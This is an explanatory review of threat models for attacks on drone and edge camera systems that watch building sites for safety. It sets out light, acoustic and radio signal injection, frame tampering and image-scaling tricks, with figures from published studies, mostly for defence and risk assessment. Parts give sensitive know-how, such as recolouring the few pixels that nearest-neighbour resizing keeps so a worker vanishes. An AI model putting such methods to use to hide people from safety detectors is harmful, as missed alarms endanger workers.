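# Threat Models for Adversarial Attacks on Drone and Edge Camera Systems Used for Safety Monitoring

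## How camera monitoring works and what a threat model specifies

Automated safety monitoring uses cameras and software to detect danger to people or property and raise an alarm. The danger may be a worker in the path of a crane, smoke in a warehouse or a blocked emergency exit. The cameras are mounted on masts, walls or drones. In many systems, the neural network that analyses the video runs on an edge device, which can be the camera itself, the drone or a small computer nearby. Running the network there rather than in a data centre shortens the delay between event and alarm, saves bandwidth and can keep pictures of people on the site.

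An adversary can interfere with a camera monitoring system at many points. A threat model specifies who the adversary is, what they want, what they know, what they can access and what limits them. Calling a system secure or vulnerable means little without a threat model, because the same system may withstand a passer-by with a printed sign but fail against a contractor who can replace its software.

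The running example is a building site with twelve fixed cameras and one drone hovering at 50 metres. An alarm sounds when a person enters the crane's exclusion zone, where nobody may stand while the crane is working. The drone's camera has 4,000 by 3,000 pixels and a horizontal field of view of 84 degrees. Pointed straight down, it covers a strip of ground 2 × 50 × tan 42°, or about 90 metres, wide, so each pixel covers roughly 2.3 centimetres. The system shrinks the picture to 640 by 480 pixels before passing it to the model, and each pixel then covers about 14 centimetres. A worker whose shoulders are half a metre wide spans 22 pixels in the camera's original picture but fewer than four in the model's input.

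### From the scene to the alarm

Light from the site passes through the lens and falls on the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. The readout circuit turns the charge in each cell into a number. Many sensors do this row by row, so the top and bottom of one picture record slightly different moments. Each cell usually measures only one colour. The image signal processor, which may be a chip or software, fills in the missing colours, adjusts brightness and white balance, and suppresses noise. Because sensors and processing vary, two cameras pointed at the same worker can deliver noticeably different pixels.

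Software then shrinks the picture to the size the network accepts. Ye and Kyrkou (2026), in *A Review of Vision-based Vehicle Detection for UAV-based Traffic Monitoring*, resized every image to 640 by 640 pixels when they compared detectors on drone footage. On the building site, this shrinking leaves about one pixel for every 39 the camera recorded. Alternatively, software can cut the full picture into overlapping tiles and run the detector on each. Ye and Kyrkou cite gains of up to 14.5% in average precision from tiling on aerial datasets, but the device must then run the network many times per picture.

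The object detector is the neural network that finds objects in the picture. Its first layers turn the pixels into maps of visual features at several scales, and its last layers (the "head") predict boxes at many positions on those maps. Each box comes with a class, such as "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score can be used to rank boxes by how strongly the features match the class, but it is not a reliable probability that the object is there.

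Very small objects can cause problems during training. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the developer's description of a widely used detector family, explains that a common training method matches each labelled object with grid positions inside its box. An object smaller than the finest grid spacing, commonly eight pixels, may contain no such position, and the network then learns nothing from it. The worker under the drone, at fewer than four pixels, is smaller than this spacing. The new version of the detector corrects the matching.

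Since neighbouring positions respond to the same object, a detector typically produces several boxes for one worker. Most detectors remove the duplicates with a separate step called non-maximum suppression:

1. The software discards all boxes whose score lies below a threshold.
2. It keeps the box with the highest remaining score.
3. It deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps this one too much. The measure of overlap is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together.
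4. It repeats the second and third steps with the boxes that are left.

Suppose two boxes for one worker score 0.9 and 0.7 and overlap by 0.8. If the overlap limit is 0.5, the procedure correctly removes the lower-scoring box. But boxes for two workers standing shoulder to shoulder can also overlap by more than 0.5, and then the procedure removes the only box for one of them. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) notes that the thresholds often need tuning for each setting.

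According to the comparison in *YOLO26* (2026), YOLOv5 depends on non-maximum suppression, but the newer YOLOv10 and YOLO26 do not. Jocher and colleagues train YOLO26 with two heads, one that learns from many boxes per object and one that learns to give a single box, and normally only the second runs in use. A threat model has to record which kind of detector is installed, because an attack on non-maximum suppression has no target in a detector that doesn't use it. With both kinds, someone still chooses the score above which a box counts as a person.

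A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame and gives each worker a number. One common type uses a box's past motion to predict where it will appear next, then matches new boxes to that prediction. Some trackers also use low-scoring boxes to keep following a worker who is briefly blurred or partly hidden. Hiding a person from the detector in one frame may therefore have little practical effect if the system recovers the person's identity over time, as Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*.

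The alarm rule compares each track with a map of the exclusion zone. For a fixed camera, an engineer can draw the zone onto the picture once. The drone needs its position and camera angle to work out where on the ground a pixel lies, so a false position can put a correctly detected worker on the wrong side of the zone's boundary. If the drone also moves to follow what it detects, the system becomes a closed loop in which each output changes the next input. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, warn that errors in perception can then spread into planning and control with little human oversight.

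The alarm either goes to an operator, who looks at it and stops the crane, or sets off a siren automatically. What the operator receives varies. *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026) describes a working system on a single-board computer in which a detector extracts facts from the picture, a local language model writes them up, and only the text alert leaves the device. This protects the privacy of the people in the picture, but whoever reads the alert has no image to check it against.

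### From stored footage back to the device

The second path is slower and runs in the opposite direction. Cameras store footage, and engineers select some of it for training because there is too much to label. People then draw a box around each worker and name the class, often using another model to help. A training program adjusts the weights, the millions of numbers that determine what the network computes, until the network's boxes come close to the labelled ones. Engineers test the new model, compress it for the device and send it out as an update.

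The two paths meet at the camera, because a frame that passes through the detector today can become a training example next month. A person standing in view may therefore influence a later model without access to a computer, if those frames are selected for training. Selection can also do damage without an attacker, for example when a rule keeps only the clips around alarms and so never collects the workers the detector missed.

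Compression usually means quantization, which stores the weights, and often the intermediate results, with fewer bits, typically converting 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers. In the fastest variant, the converter first runs sample images through the network to find the range of values it must represent. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) used 1,000 images. The finished model therefore also depends on this sample.

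### What changes on a small device

Drones and edge cameras have less computing power than data centres. Ye and Kyrkou measured the medium-sized detector YOLO11m at 5.2 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card. On a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer suited to drones, it took 33.9 milliseconds at a power limit of 40 watts and 86.6 at 10 watts, which is fewer than twelve images a second. The smallest version, YOLO11n, processed almost 44 images a second at 10 watts, but its mean average precision (mAP) on drone footage was 37.6%, against 46.3% for YOLO11m. mAP is the usual accuracy score for detectors, from 0 to 100%, and accounts for both missed objects and false detections. Because drones need to save power to stay in the air, they will tend to carry the less accurate model.

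Reduced precision also lowers accuracy, by an amount that varies with the model and the image. Karimov and colleagues converted five sizes of the detector YOLO12 to 8-bit integers. The converted models ran about 1.5 to 3.3 times faster and lost roughly 3 to 7 points of mAP on clean images, with the largest loss in the smallest model. Blurring the images mostly affected the 8-bit and original versions about equally, but adding noise affected the 8-bit versions more. Model size mattered more than precision, however. Medium noise lowered the smallest model's score by 59% at full precision and 61% at 8 bits, and the largest model's by 27% and 35%. The tests ran on a desktop graphics card, so the speeds do not carry over to a drone, and they used artificial noise, so the losses reflect poor image quality rather than an adversary's attack.

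Work on image classifiers, which label a whole picture instead of drawing boxes, suggests that the ordinary acceptance test can miss part of the damage from compression. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026), converting four networks of similar accuracy to 8 bits lowered accuracy by about six points in two of them and by only one or two points in the others. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that 4-bit weights lowered one network's accuracy by four points on sketches, which were unlike its training data, and that the drop did not appear on the standard test images. Compression can also weaken a defence. *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which adversarial training, which uses deliberately manipulated images with correct labels, lost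 much of its effect when the weights were converted from 32-bit to 8-bit form. Robustness tests should therefore use the compressed version that the devices will run.

Edge devices are also physically exposed, unlike a server in a locked room. A camera on a scaffold, for example, may be within reach of anyone with a ladder. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) reports that this exposure makes it easier to extract cryptographic keys, install malicious firmware (the low-level software that runs the device) and cause faults through the environment. Control of the firmware is especially powerful because it lets an attacker alter the stored sensor values or redirect the model's execution. The review also identifies the update mechanism as an entry point for attackers.

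Updates arrive slowly because someone has to collect examples of a failure, then retrain, compress, test and distribute the model, and a drone may have to land before it can install the new version. Each device keeps the old weakness until it is updated, and all thirteen cameras on the site share that weakness if they run the same model.

### The parts of a threat model

The common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning comes from a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The latest edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of learning at which the attack takes place. These correspond to goal, knowledge, access and timing, four of the five parts of a usable threat model. The fifth is constraints, which NIST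 does not treat as a separate dimension.

In safety monitoring, an attacker's **goal** is to cause one of three harmful outcomes. The first is a missed danger, such as a worker standing in the exclusion zone while the siren stays silent. This is the most serious outcome for the person concerned, and nothing in the system's own output reveals it. The second is a false alarm, which stops the crane when nobody is in danger. A single false alarm does little harm, but a crew that hears the siren ten times a day for no reason may learn to ignore it or switch it off, which leads to missed dangers as well. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, calls the deliberate destruction of trust in a system "reputational compromise". The third outcome is loss of view, when the camera delivers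 no usable picture or the device can no longer process it in time. This is easier to notice than a missed danger, provided the system has a check for it.

In NIST's terms, a missed danger and a false alarm are integrity violations, and loss of view is an availability breakdown. A third category, privacy compromise, covers the theft of training data or the model. Such theft does not endanger a worker directly, but an attacker can use what they learn from a stolen model in a later attack that does.

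**Knowledge.** In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, they have little or none, though they may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST calls anything in between "gray-box", such as an attack by someone who knows the architecture but not the weights. Researchers run white-box tests mainly to find out how bad the worst case is.

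The building site shows why the boundary is hard to draw. An outsider cannot submit pictures to the camera and can at most walk around and listen for the siren. But Jocher and colleagues have published the YOLO26 code and models for anyone to download. If the supplier installed a published model unchanged, an attacker who guesses the version has nearly white-box knowledge. If the supplier retrained it on site footage, the attacker has to prepare the attack on the public version without knowing whether it will work on the private one. Researchers call this transfer, and the relevant measure is the attack's success rate on the private model.

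**Access.** ETSI summarizes attacks on AI systems as attempts to make a model do, learn or reveal the wrong thing. The first two, evasion and poisoning, require different access. Evasion alters the input to a trained model during use, without changing the model. Poisoning alters the training data, labels or weights so that the model itself is faulty. NIST's list of attacker capabilities includes control over training data, model parameters, source code and inputs during use. Input control is too broad a category for cameras because it covers both putting a sticker on a helmet, which requires access to the site, and altering pixels on a network cable, which requires access to the equipment.

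**Timing.** Evasion takes effect at once and usually ends when the attacker stops. Poisoning takes effect only after the next training round and update, then lasts until someone replaces the model. The attacker may also choose when to trigger an attack. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe clothing that heats up on demand, disturbing thermal cameras only when the wearer wants it to, so a system can pass every test beforehand and still fail during an attack.

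A threat model also specifies the attacker's constraints. An attacker may have to avoid guards' attention, work in any weather, stay within a budget or succeed at the first attempt. Optics can also limit an attack. A printed pattern half a metre wide reaches the drone's model as a patch fewer than four pixels across, however detailed the print, while a fixed camera ten metres away may resolve it well. An attacker who poisons the training set may be able to add pictures but not choose their labels. A good threat model also states what it excludes, so that readers can tell which failures a defence is not meant to catch. *TERMon* (2026), which proposes a hardware monitor for edge devices, assumes an attacker who can flip bits in the memory that holds the weights, and excludes faults in the arithmetic units, the registers and the control flow.

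A complete threat model for the building site might describe a subcontractor who wants one entry into the exclusion zone to go unreported during a night shift. The subcontractor knows the make of the fixed cameras but not the model's weights, can walk anywhere outside the zone, has no login, and cannot carry anything that a foreman would question.

### A real case: GuardAI

GuardAI is a research project that the European Union is funding from October 2024 to September 2027. In its first use case, drones with colour cameras, laser scanners (LiDAR) and GPS monitor city centres, transport hubs and critical infrastructure. The project's website lists two attack surfaces, the points at which an attacker can act: physical objects in the scene, such as stickers, and the pixel values, which can be manipulated digitally. Savva and colleagues add a third, the drones' radio links, which an attacker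 can jam.

The project plans to fly drones over populated areas, stage all three kinds of attack, and measure the time from detection to countermeasure, the share of successful defences, and the false positives and false negatives. An early experiment used random noise in place of an attacker. The noise lowered the mAP of a vehicle detector from 39.9% to 16.2% when it used colour images alone, and from 53.3% to 20.9% when it had an infrared camera as a fallback. The infrared camera raised the score both with and without noise, but the noise reduced the score by about 60% in either setup. A disturbance computed for a particular detector would probably do more harm than random noise of equal strength.

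The use case specifies the attacker's access but not the attacker's knowledge, two of the five parts of a threat model. Savva and colleagues do not say whether the attacker has the detector's weights. They also do not list poisoned training data among the attacks on the drones, so the planned flights will test the path from scene to alarm but not the path from footage, through training, back to the device.

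## Interference with the camera by light, sound and radio waves

GuardAI's three attack surfaces do not include the camera hardware, but an attacker can aim light, sound or radio waves at it so that a sensor records something that is not in the scene. Researchers call this signal injection. The attacker needs no login and changes no software, so the detector works as designed but on a false picture.

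Light, sound and radio waves interfere with a camera at different points. Light enters through the lens. Sound shakes the motion sensors that keep the camera steady, which moves or blurs the view. Radio waves induce voltages in the wiring behind the image sensor, after the light has become an electrical signal. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, call an attack with light "pre-transducer" and an attack on the wiring "post-transducer", the transducer being the part that turns light into charge. A guard on the site may be able to see a bright beam but cannot see a radio wave.

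### Light

The crudest attack blinds the camera with a bright beam of light. Each cell of the sensor can hold only so much charge, and once the beam fills it, the cell outputs its maximum value regardless of the scene. A worker in that part of the frame appears the same white as the ground behind him. Köhler and colleagues describe pointing a laser at a vehicle's camera as a cheap and effective way to disable its driver assistance. A strong enough beam can also permanently damage the sensor. *Learning to See Through Flare* (2025) cites work on the damage thresholds of silicon cameras and on lasers as weapons against drones.

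Blinding a camera with light blocks its view, and a simple check can raise an alarm when a frame suddenly becomes over-exposed. On a building site, low sun and welding could also trigger this check, so someone has to decide how long glare may last before the system reports it.

A subtler attack exploits row-by-row readout, known as a rolling shutter. If a sensor with 3,000 rows takes a thirtieth of a second to read a frame, it moves to the next row every 11 microseconds. Because the rows are read at different times, a lamp that flickers faster than the frame rate brightens some rows and misses others. The frame then shows stripes, even though a person looking at the lamp may see a steady glow. Long exposures at night make the stripes broader and softer because each row gathers light throughout its exposure.

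A stripe across a worker changes the features the detector computes and can push the score for "person" below the threshold, so the siren does not sound. To have this effect, the stripe must remain visible after the image is shrunk for the model. On the drone, six camera rows become roughly one row of the model's input, so a stripe much thinner than six rows loses most of its contrast.

Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues described this weakness in *They See Me Rollin'* (2021). According to the later paper on CCD sensors, the attacker needs a clear line of sight and can only brighten whole rows, not draw a chosen shape. Precise effects also require precise timing. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) summarizes a laser attack that made a vehicle's camera register a red traffic light as green and a green one as red. The attacker had to synchronize the laser with the camera and keep it aimed at a moving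 car. An attacker would not have to track a camera fixed to a mast, but would still have to synchronize the laser with it.

*Lights, Camera, Attack* (September 2026) uses pulsed light against cameras that merge several exposures to cope with deep shadow and bright sky. Because the exposures happen at different moments, a pulse can affect one and miss another. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attacker who scratches the lens of a vehicle's camera so that light produces streaks, which mislead software that estimates distance and detects objects in three dimensions. The attacker touches the camera only once and uses no lamp, so a guard who watches the scene for suspicious lamps would find nothing. The defence has to be an inspection of the lens, which is easy to add to the maintenance round for a camera on a scaffold.

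### Sound

A flying drone tilts and vibrates, so its camera usually hangs in a gimbal, a motorized mount that turns to counter the drone's movement. The gimbal relies on an inertial measurement unit, a set of small sensors that measure rotation and acceleration. These sensors contain tiny moving parts that have natural frequencies. Sound at one of these frequencies shakes the parts, and the unit registers a rotation that is not happening. The motors then turn the camera to compensate.

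Researchers used sound to disturb the gyroscopes of drones as early as 2015. Ji, Cheng and colleagues applied the idea to object detection in *Poltergeist* (2021), where sound from a speaker disrupted a smartphone's image stabilization and blurred the picture until a detector made mistakes. *Banshee* (2026) lists *Poltergeist* among several earlier acoustic attacks, including one that used a laser to interfere with a drone's gimbal.

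The effect of blur is hard for an attacker to control. *Poster: Target Switch Attacks on Gimbal-Stabilized Visual Tracking Systems via Acoustic Injection* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) presents Banshee as a way to push the camera's view in a chosen direction with sound. The attack targets a drone that follows a selected person. A well-timed shift of the view disrupts the tracker's prediction and can make it follow someone else.

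Before the attack, the attacker obtains a gimbal of the same model as the drone's and measures how it moves in response to sound. During the attack, the attacker's computer runs a surrogate tracker of the same general type as the one on the drone. The computer predicts where the drone and the people will be, works out which camera movements would make the surrogate switch targets, and plays the sound that should produce those movements. The sound comes from a distant speaker or a small transducer fixed to the gimbal.

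Li and colleagues measured the response of the gimbals on two commercial drone models and then simulated flights with five trackers. The poster's abstract reports a 98.3% success rate in simulation, but the body reports 96.1%, made up of 80.6% in which the tracker switched to the wrong target and 15.5% in which it lost the target. In real-world tests on one commercial drone, on the bench and in flight, the overall success rate was 95.5%. The poster does not give the number of real-world trials or the distance between the speaker and the drone.

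The real-world attack is called black-box because the attacker has no access to the drone's software. But the attacker does know the make of the gimbal, the three-dimensional positions of the drone and the people below it, and the direction in which the gimbal is moving at each moment. The version with an attached transducer also requires the attacker to have handled the drone before take-off.

Acoustic insulation around the gyroscope or better signal electronics would help defend against acoustic attacks, but both are awkward to retrofit because they require changes to the gimbal. Li and colleagues argue that software correction is difficult because the induced movements are large and fast. Other attacks on tracking, such as FlyTrap, use a printed pattern instead of sound.

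The twelve fixed cameras on the building site have little exposure to this attack if they have no gimbal or motorized stabilizer. The drone is more exposed, even though it watches a zone instead of following one person. If the gimbal turns by one degree and the software doesn't register it, the point at the centre of a picture taken from 50 metres shifts by 50 × tan 1°, or about 0.9 metres. A worker just inside the exclusion zone could then appear to be outside it. This is a geometric estimate that Li and colleagues did not test.

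### Radio waves

Any wire picks up radio waves to some extent, including the cable or circuit track that carries the picture from the sensor to the processor. Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks*, reviewed more than 80 papers on such interference and describe the voltage at the receiving circuit as

V(t) = V_true(t) + T(V_adv(t)).

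V_true is the genuine signal, V_adv is the attacker's transmission, and T represents how that transmission changes before it reaches the receiving circuit, including loss over distance and the effects of antenna angle and the housing. The circuit receives only the sum of V_true and T(V_adv). A digital circuit reads a 0 or a 1 by comparing this sum with a voltage threshold, so a large enough disturbance flips the bit.

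In a CMOS sensor, the type found in almost all consumer and surveillance cameras, a few wrong bits can spoil a broad band of the picture. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, explain the sequence:

1. The radio wave flips bits in the row that the sensor is sending.
2. A checksum, which is there to catch transmission errors, reveals the fault, and the system discards the whole row.
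3. The following rows move up to fill the gap.
4. The image signal processor reconstructs the colours as if nothing were missing. Rows of red and green cells alternate with rows of green and blue ones, so after the shift it assigns the wrong colours, and a coloured strip crosses the picture.

In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) were the first to explain these strips and to produce them on purpose. They attacked eight off-the-shelf camera systems in five categories, all in their original packaging, from up to 30 centimetres away. A single strip could hide an object, create a false one or change an object's class. The highest success rates were 98.5% for objects and 80.4% for persons. These are maxima over several detectors and goals, so they represent the attacker's best case rather than the average result.

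The published GlitchHiker images were photographs of a monitor showing traffic scenes. To test real scenes, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took 94 pairs of street photos from a bridge. Each pair had one normal photo and one taken during an attack with a magnetic probe about two centimetres from the camera's cable. They also fine-tuned three detectors on the normal photos. On the street photos, the attack cut the mAP of YOLOv8 from 68.0% to 31.1%, and that of the older Faster R-CNN from 67.6% to 50.5%. The mAP of Co-DETR, a larger transformer-based detector, fell only from 90.3% to 88.4%.

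The fine-tuned results may overstate Co-DETR's resistance, because the detectors had already seen a normal photo of each test scene, which may have helped them find objects under a strip. Without fine-tuning, Co-DETR dropped from 31.6% to 26.8% and YOLOv8 from 26.9% to 21.0%, so their losses were much closer than with fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also observed that the high camera position made people and cars look small, and that Faster R-CNN missed small objects especially often under attack. Safety cameras on masts have the same viewing angle.

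In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an antenna about five centimetres from the cable to produce translucent red, green and blue bands over the whole picture, with no rows lost. They think it highly likely that the signal acts on the pixels before the sensor converts them into numbers. If so, a checksum would not detect the attack, because the sensor computes it from values that are already wrong.

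One study filmed 93 street scenes from a screen and ran six detectors on the pictures. Recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, fell from 0.709 to 0.550 for the small model YOLO11n and from 0.750 to 0.555 for YOLOv8n. Faster R-CNN's recall barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.735. YOLOv8n's precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, rose from 0.736 to 0.810, so a site manager who judged it by its false alarms would have thought it was improving while it missed more people. The small YOLO models, which suit edge devices, lost the most recall in this study.

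#### CCD cameras and false images

CCD sensors are now rare in ordinary surveillance but remain in use in industrial automation, science and the military. In a CMOS sensor every pixel has its own measuring circuit. A CCD sensor moves the charge of all pixels, one after another, through a single circuit, which gives an attacker a way to reach individual pixels. Köhler and colleagues express the brightness of a pixel under attack as

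Y = α(C_l + C_m),

where C_l is the charge from real light, C_m the charge that the attacker adds, and α the camera's amplification. C_m cannot be negative in this model, so the attacker can brighten a pixel but not darken it. In dim light the camera raises α, which amplifies the false signal as well. Köhler and colleagues assumed that the attacker cannot see the camera's output and so cannot synchronize with it. As a result, their injected pictures drifted across the frame.

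In *GhostShot*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) injected monochrome or coloured patterns into 15 CCD cameras from 40 centimetres away, under various lighting conditions. In tests on fire detection, the same equipment caused both a false alarm and a missed fire. The attack made the detector report a fire with 0.77 confidence in a scene without one, and made it miss a real fire that it had recognized with 0.78 confidence. In a night-vision test on 60 images, the attack made a detector report nonexistent people and cars in over 90% of attempts.

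An operator who checks the picture might not notice the deception. In a questionnaire by Ren and colleagues, 40 people judged images with 58% accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish controlling attacks, which can place a believable flame in a picture, from disrupting attacks, which only spoil the picture. For a controlling attack, the attacker needs the exact timing of the target's sampling and a similar device to practise on, whereas a disrupting attack requires only a rough idea of the operating frequency and can use a continuous wave. Drones are poor targets for controlling attacks because a small change in distance or angle alters T, and the review lists the known attacks on drone cameras as disrupting only. Disruption can be enough to hide a worker, but the attacker cannot be sure that a strip will cross the right part of the frame.

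### Detecting radio interference with shielded pixels

Electronic devices must meet standards for electromagnetic compatibility, which limit accidental interference. Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that compliant devices remain vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Metal shielding weakens the attacker's signal, but an attacker with more power can compensate. Overcoming 40 decibels of shielding takes 10,000 times the transmitted power. Replacing the cable with optical fibre removes that entry point but requires a redesign.

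Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, propose to detect the attack with pixels that many sensors already contain. These pixels lie under an opaque cover along the edge of the sensor, and manufacturers use them to measure the sensor's output in complete darkness. Light from the scene cannot reach them, but a radio wave that disturbs a row also disturbs the covered pixels in that row.

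The system reports an attack if the value K of a shielded pixel is greater than a threshold θ. Without an attack, K consists only of noise n, and N(x) is the probability that the noise is no greater than x. The defender chooses θ so that N(θ) = 1 − ε, where ε is a small false-alarm rate. The paper sets N(θ) equal to ε, but with a small ε that would flag almost every normal pixel.

Suppose the attack raises the shielded pixel by δ. It escapes notice only if n + δ is still no greater than θ, which has the probability N(θ − δ). To change something visible, the attacker must usually alter several rows. If the rows are independent, the chance of escaping in all r of them is

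(N(θ − δ))^r.

If the attacker has a 90% chance of escaping in one row, the chance of escaping in every row is 35% over 10 rows, about 10% over 22 rows and 0.5% over 50 rows. A worker's shoulders are 22 pixels wide in the drone's original picture.

Assuming independence between rows favours the defender, because one radio wave affects neighbouring rows in similar ways. False alarms also add up across rows, so a sensor with 1,944 rows needs a false-alarm rate ε of about five in a million per row to keep false alarms at 1% of frames.

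Zhang and colleagues tested four sensor models on a small computer. They covered ordinary pixels with opaque material because most commercial sensors do not let users read the shielded ones. They report a ROC-AUC of up to 99.6%, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked frame is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would give 50%. The abstract gives an equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where missed attacks and false alarms are equally frequent, as low as 0.027, but the results for individual sensors include lower values, 0.009 and 0.012, and one higher, 0.042.

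The method took 0.000135 seconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi, so an edge device could easily run it beside a detector. It also picked up weak attacks whose strips were barely noticeable. But an error rate of 2.7% at 30 frames a second still means a false flag about every 1.2 seconds, so a single flag should not stop a crane. Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest a majority vote over several frames. They calculate that an attacker would have almost no chance of escaping detection in 30 consecutive frames, but this again treats the frames as independent, when an attack that slips past the threshold in one frame has a fair chance of doing so in the next.

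The distance tests ran from 5 to 20 centimetres. At 20 centimetres the picture had no strips and the shielded pixels read as normal, so there was nothing to detect. The method should also work against a stronger transmitter farther away, but the experiments do not cover this. It would not help against a blinding lamp, because the cover over the shielded pixels keeps out the light, or against sound that turns the whole camera.

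### Tested distances and the building site

| Study | Target | Distance in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Drone gimbal, by sound | Not stated; speaker or attached transducer |
| Jiang and colleagues (2023) | Eight packaged camera systems, by radio | Up to 30 cm |
| Ren and colleagues | 15 CCD cameras, by radio | 40 cm |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | Camera cable, by radio | About 2 cm |
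| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Camera cable, by radio | About 5 cm |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | Camera cable, by radio | 5 to 20 cm; no visible effect at 20 cm |

A drone at 50 metres is 125 times as far away as the cameras in the GhostShot tests. In open space, received power falls with the square of distance, so the same effect would take about 15,600 times the power. Zhang and colleagues (2026) transmitted about 3 watts in their distance tests and still saw strips at 15 centimetres. By the same rule, an attacker would need nearly 5 kilowatts to produce them in a camera on a pole six metres from the antenna, and more than 300 kilowatts for the drone.

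These figures are rough. A directional antenna would lower them considerably. But the radio waves in these tests are several metres long, and at distances much shorter than the wavelength, the field usually weakens faster than the square rule predicts. Extrapolating from a few centimetres may therefore underestimate the power the same equipment would need.

Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a few radio attacks that worked beyond six metres, but the targets were a laser scanner and a smart speaker. They note that researchers often assume better amplifiers and antennas would extend the range but have hardly tested this. The published distances are also hard to compare because each team used different equipment and its own definition of success. Jiang and colleagues ask researchers to report the power, orientation, housing and success rate along with the distance in future studies.

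Sound also weakens as it spreads, so its pressure at 50 metres is about a fiftieth of its pressure at one metre, before counting losses in the air. Without a stated distance for Banshee's speaker, the attack's success rate is weak evidence of how well it would work on a drone flying at 50 metres.

Of the three methods, light works best at a distance because a narrow beam loses little strength over 50 metres of clear air. Blinding a camera also requires no timing, but the attacker must hit a small lens on a drone that drifts in the wind. *Fool the Stoplight* mentions a laser attack from up to 25 metres, but that laser was aimed at a traffic light, not into a camera. A camera on a pole is easier to aim at, and an attacker on the ground can target it from farther away than any of the radio experiments on cameras reached.

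An attacker using radio equipment like that in the experiments would have to climb up to the pole camera or leave a small transmitter beside it. Jiang and colleagues (2026) found very few studies that used real miniature devices rather than laboratory equipment. A person who gets that close could also cover the lens, cut the cable or substitute false video. Covering the lens or cutting the cable would show up as a loss of view, whereas the camera keeps delivering a picture during radio interference. The subcontractor in the earlier example, who cannot carry anything that a foreman would question, would have trouble explaining the signal generator, amplifier and antenna.

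## Tampering between the sensor and the model

An attacker who alters a frame after the camera has digitized it can set any pixel to any value, whereas radio interference gives only partial control over how the image is corrupted. Altering the frame requires access to the camera, the link that carries the video or the computer that runs the model.

On the building site, exposure to tampering depends on where the detector runs. If each fixed camera runs its own detector, the frames stay inside the camera until the alarm decision, and an intruder on the site's network can alter only the alerts and the copy of the video sent to the operator. If the twelve cameras send their video to one small computer in the site office, an intruder on any of those links could alter frames before the detector processes them. The same applies to a drone that streams to a computer on the ground instead of running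 the model on board.

| Step | What an attacker could change | What they would have to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Colour reconstruction | Brightness, colours, noise suppression | The camera's firmware or its settings |
| Compression | Fine detail, or the whole picture before encoding | The camera's firmware, or a recorder that re-encodes the video |
| Transmission | Any pixel, the order of frames, their timestamps | A device on the path between camera and computer |
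| Buffering | The same, and how long a frame waits | Software on the computer that runs the model |
| Resizing | Which picture the model receives | The full-size image file, or the resizing software |

Cameras differ in how much they process an image before sending it. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, used a test car whose camera sent raw, uncompressed sensor values over the car's network, so the colour reconstruction came after transmission. The protocol that carried the images also carries commands that set the exposure time and pixel format, so an intruder on such a network could darken the picture without touching the firmware. Surveillance cameras usually compress their video before sending it, which may erase very fine alterations made before compression.

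### The image-scaling attack

An attacker can exploit the resizing step without breaking into the software that performs it. The crudest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel of the large picture for each pixel of the small one and ignores the rest. Whoever controls the copied pixels controls the small picture, and the large one can still look normal. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) illustrated the idea with a picture of 4 by 4 pixels shrunk to 2 by 2, where twelve of the sixteen pixels have no effect on the result. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, automated the attack, and Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out when it succeeds. They give an upper limit for the share r of original pixels that a resizer uses:

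r ≤ (σ_h × σ_v) / (β_h × β_v).

Here β is the factor by which the image shrinks in each dimension, and σ is the width, in original pixels, of the window the resizer uses to compute each new pixel.

The drone's picture shrinks from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 640 by 480, so the scaling ratio β is 6.25 in both directions. Nearest-neighbour scaling uses a window one pixel wide, which limits r, the share of the original pixels that affect the result, to 1/39, or 2.6%. About 307,000 of the camera's 12 million pixels therefore determine everything the detector receives. In some software libraries, the smoother bilinear and bicubic methods use windows two and four pixels wide, which raises the limit to 10% for bilinear and 41% for bicubic.

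A 22-by-22-pixel square around the worker contains 484 pixels, but nearest-neighbour scaling uses only 9 to 16 of them. An attacker who gave those pixels the colour of the ground would remove the worker from the detector's input. An operator who opened the full-size picture would still see him, with some specks on his jacket. The published tests mostly replaced the whole picture and used image classifiers, but the attack takes place before any model runs. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) also covers attacks that change only part of the picture.

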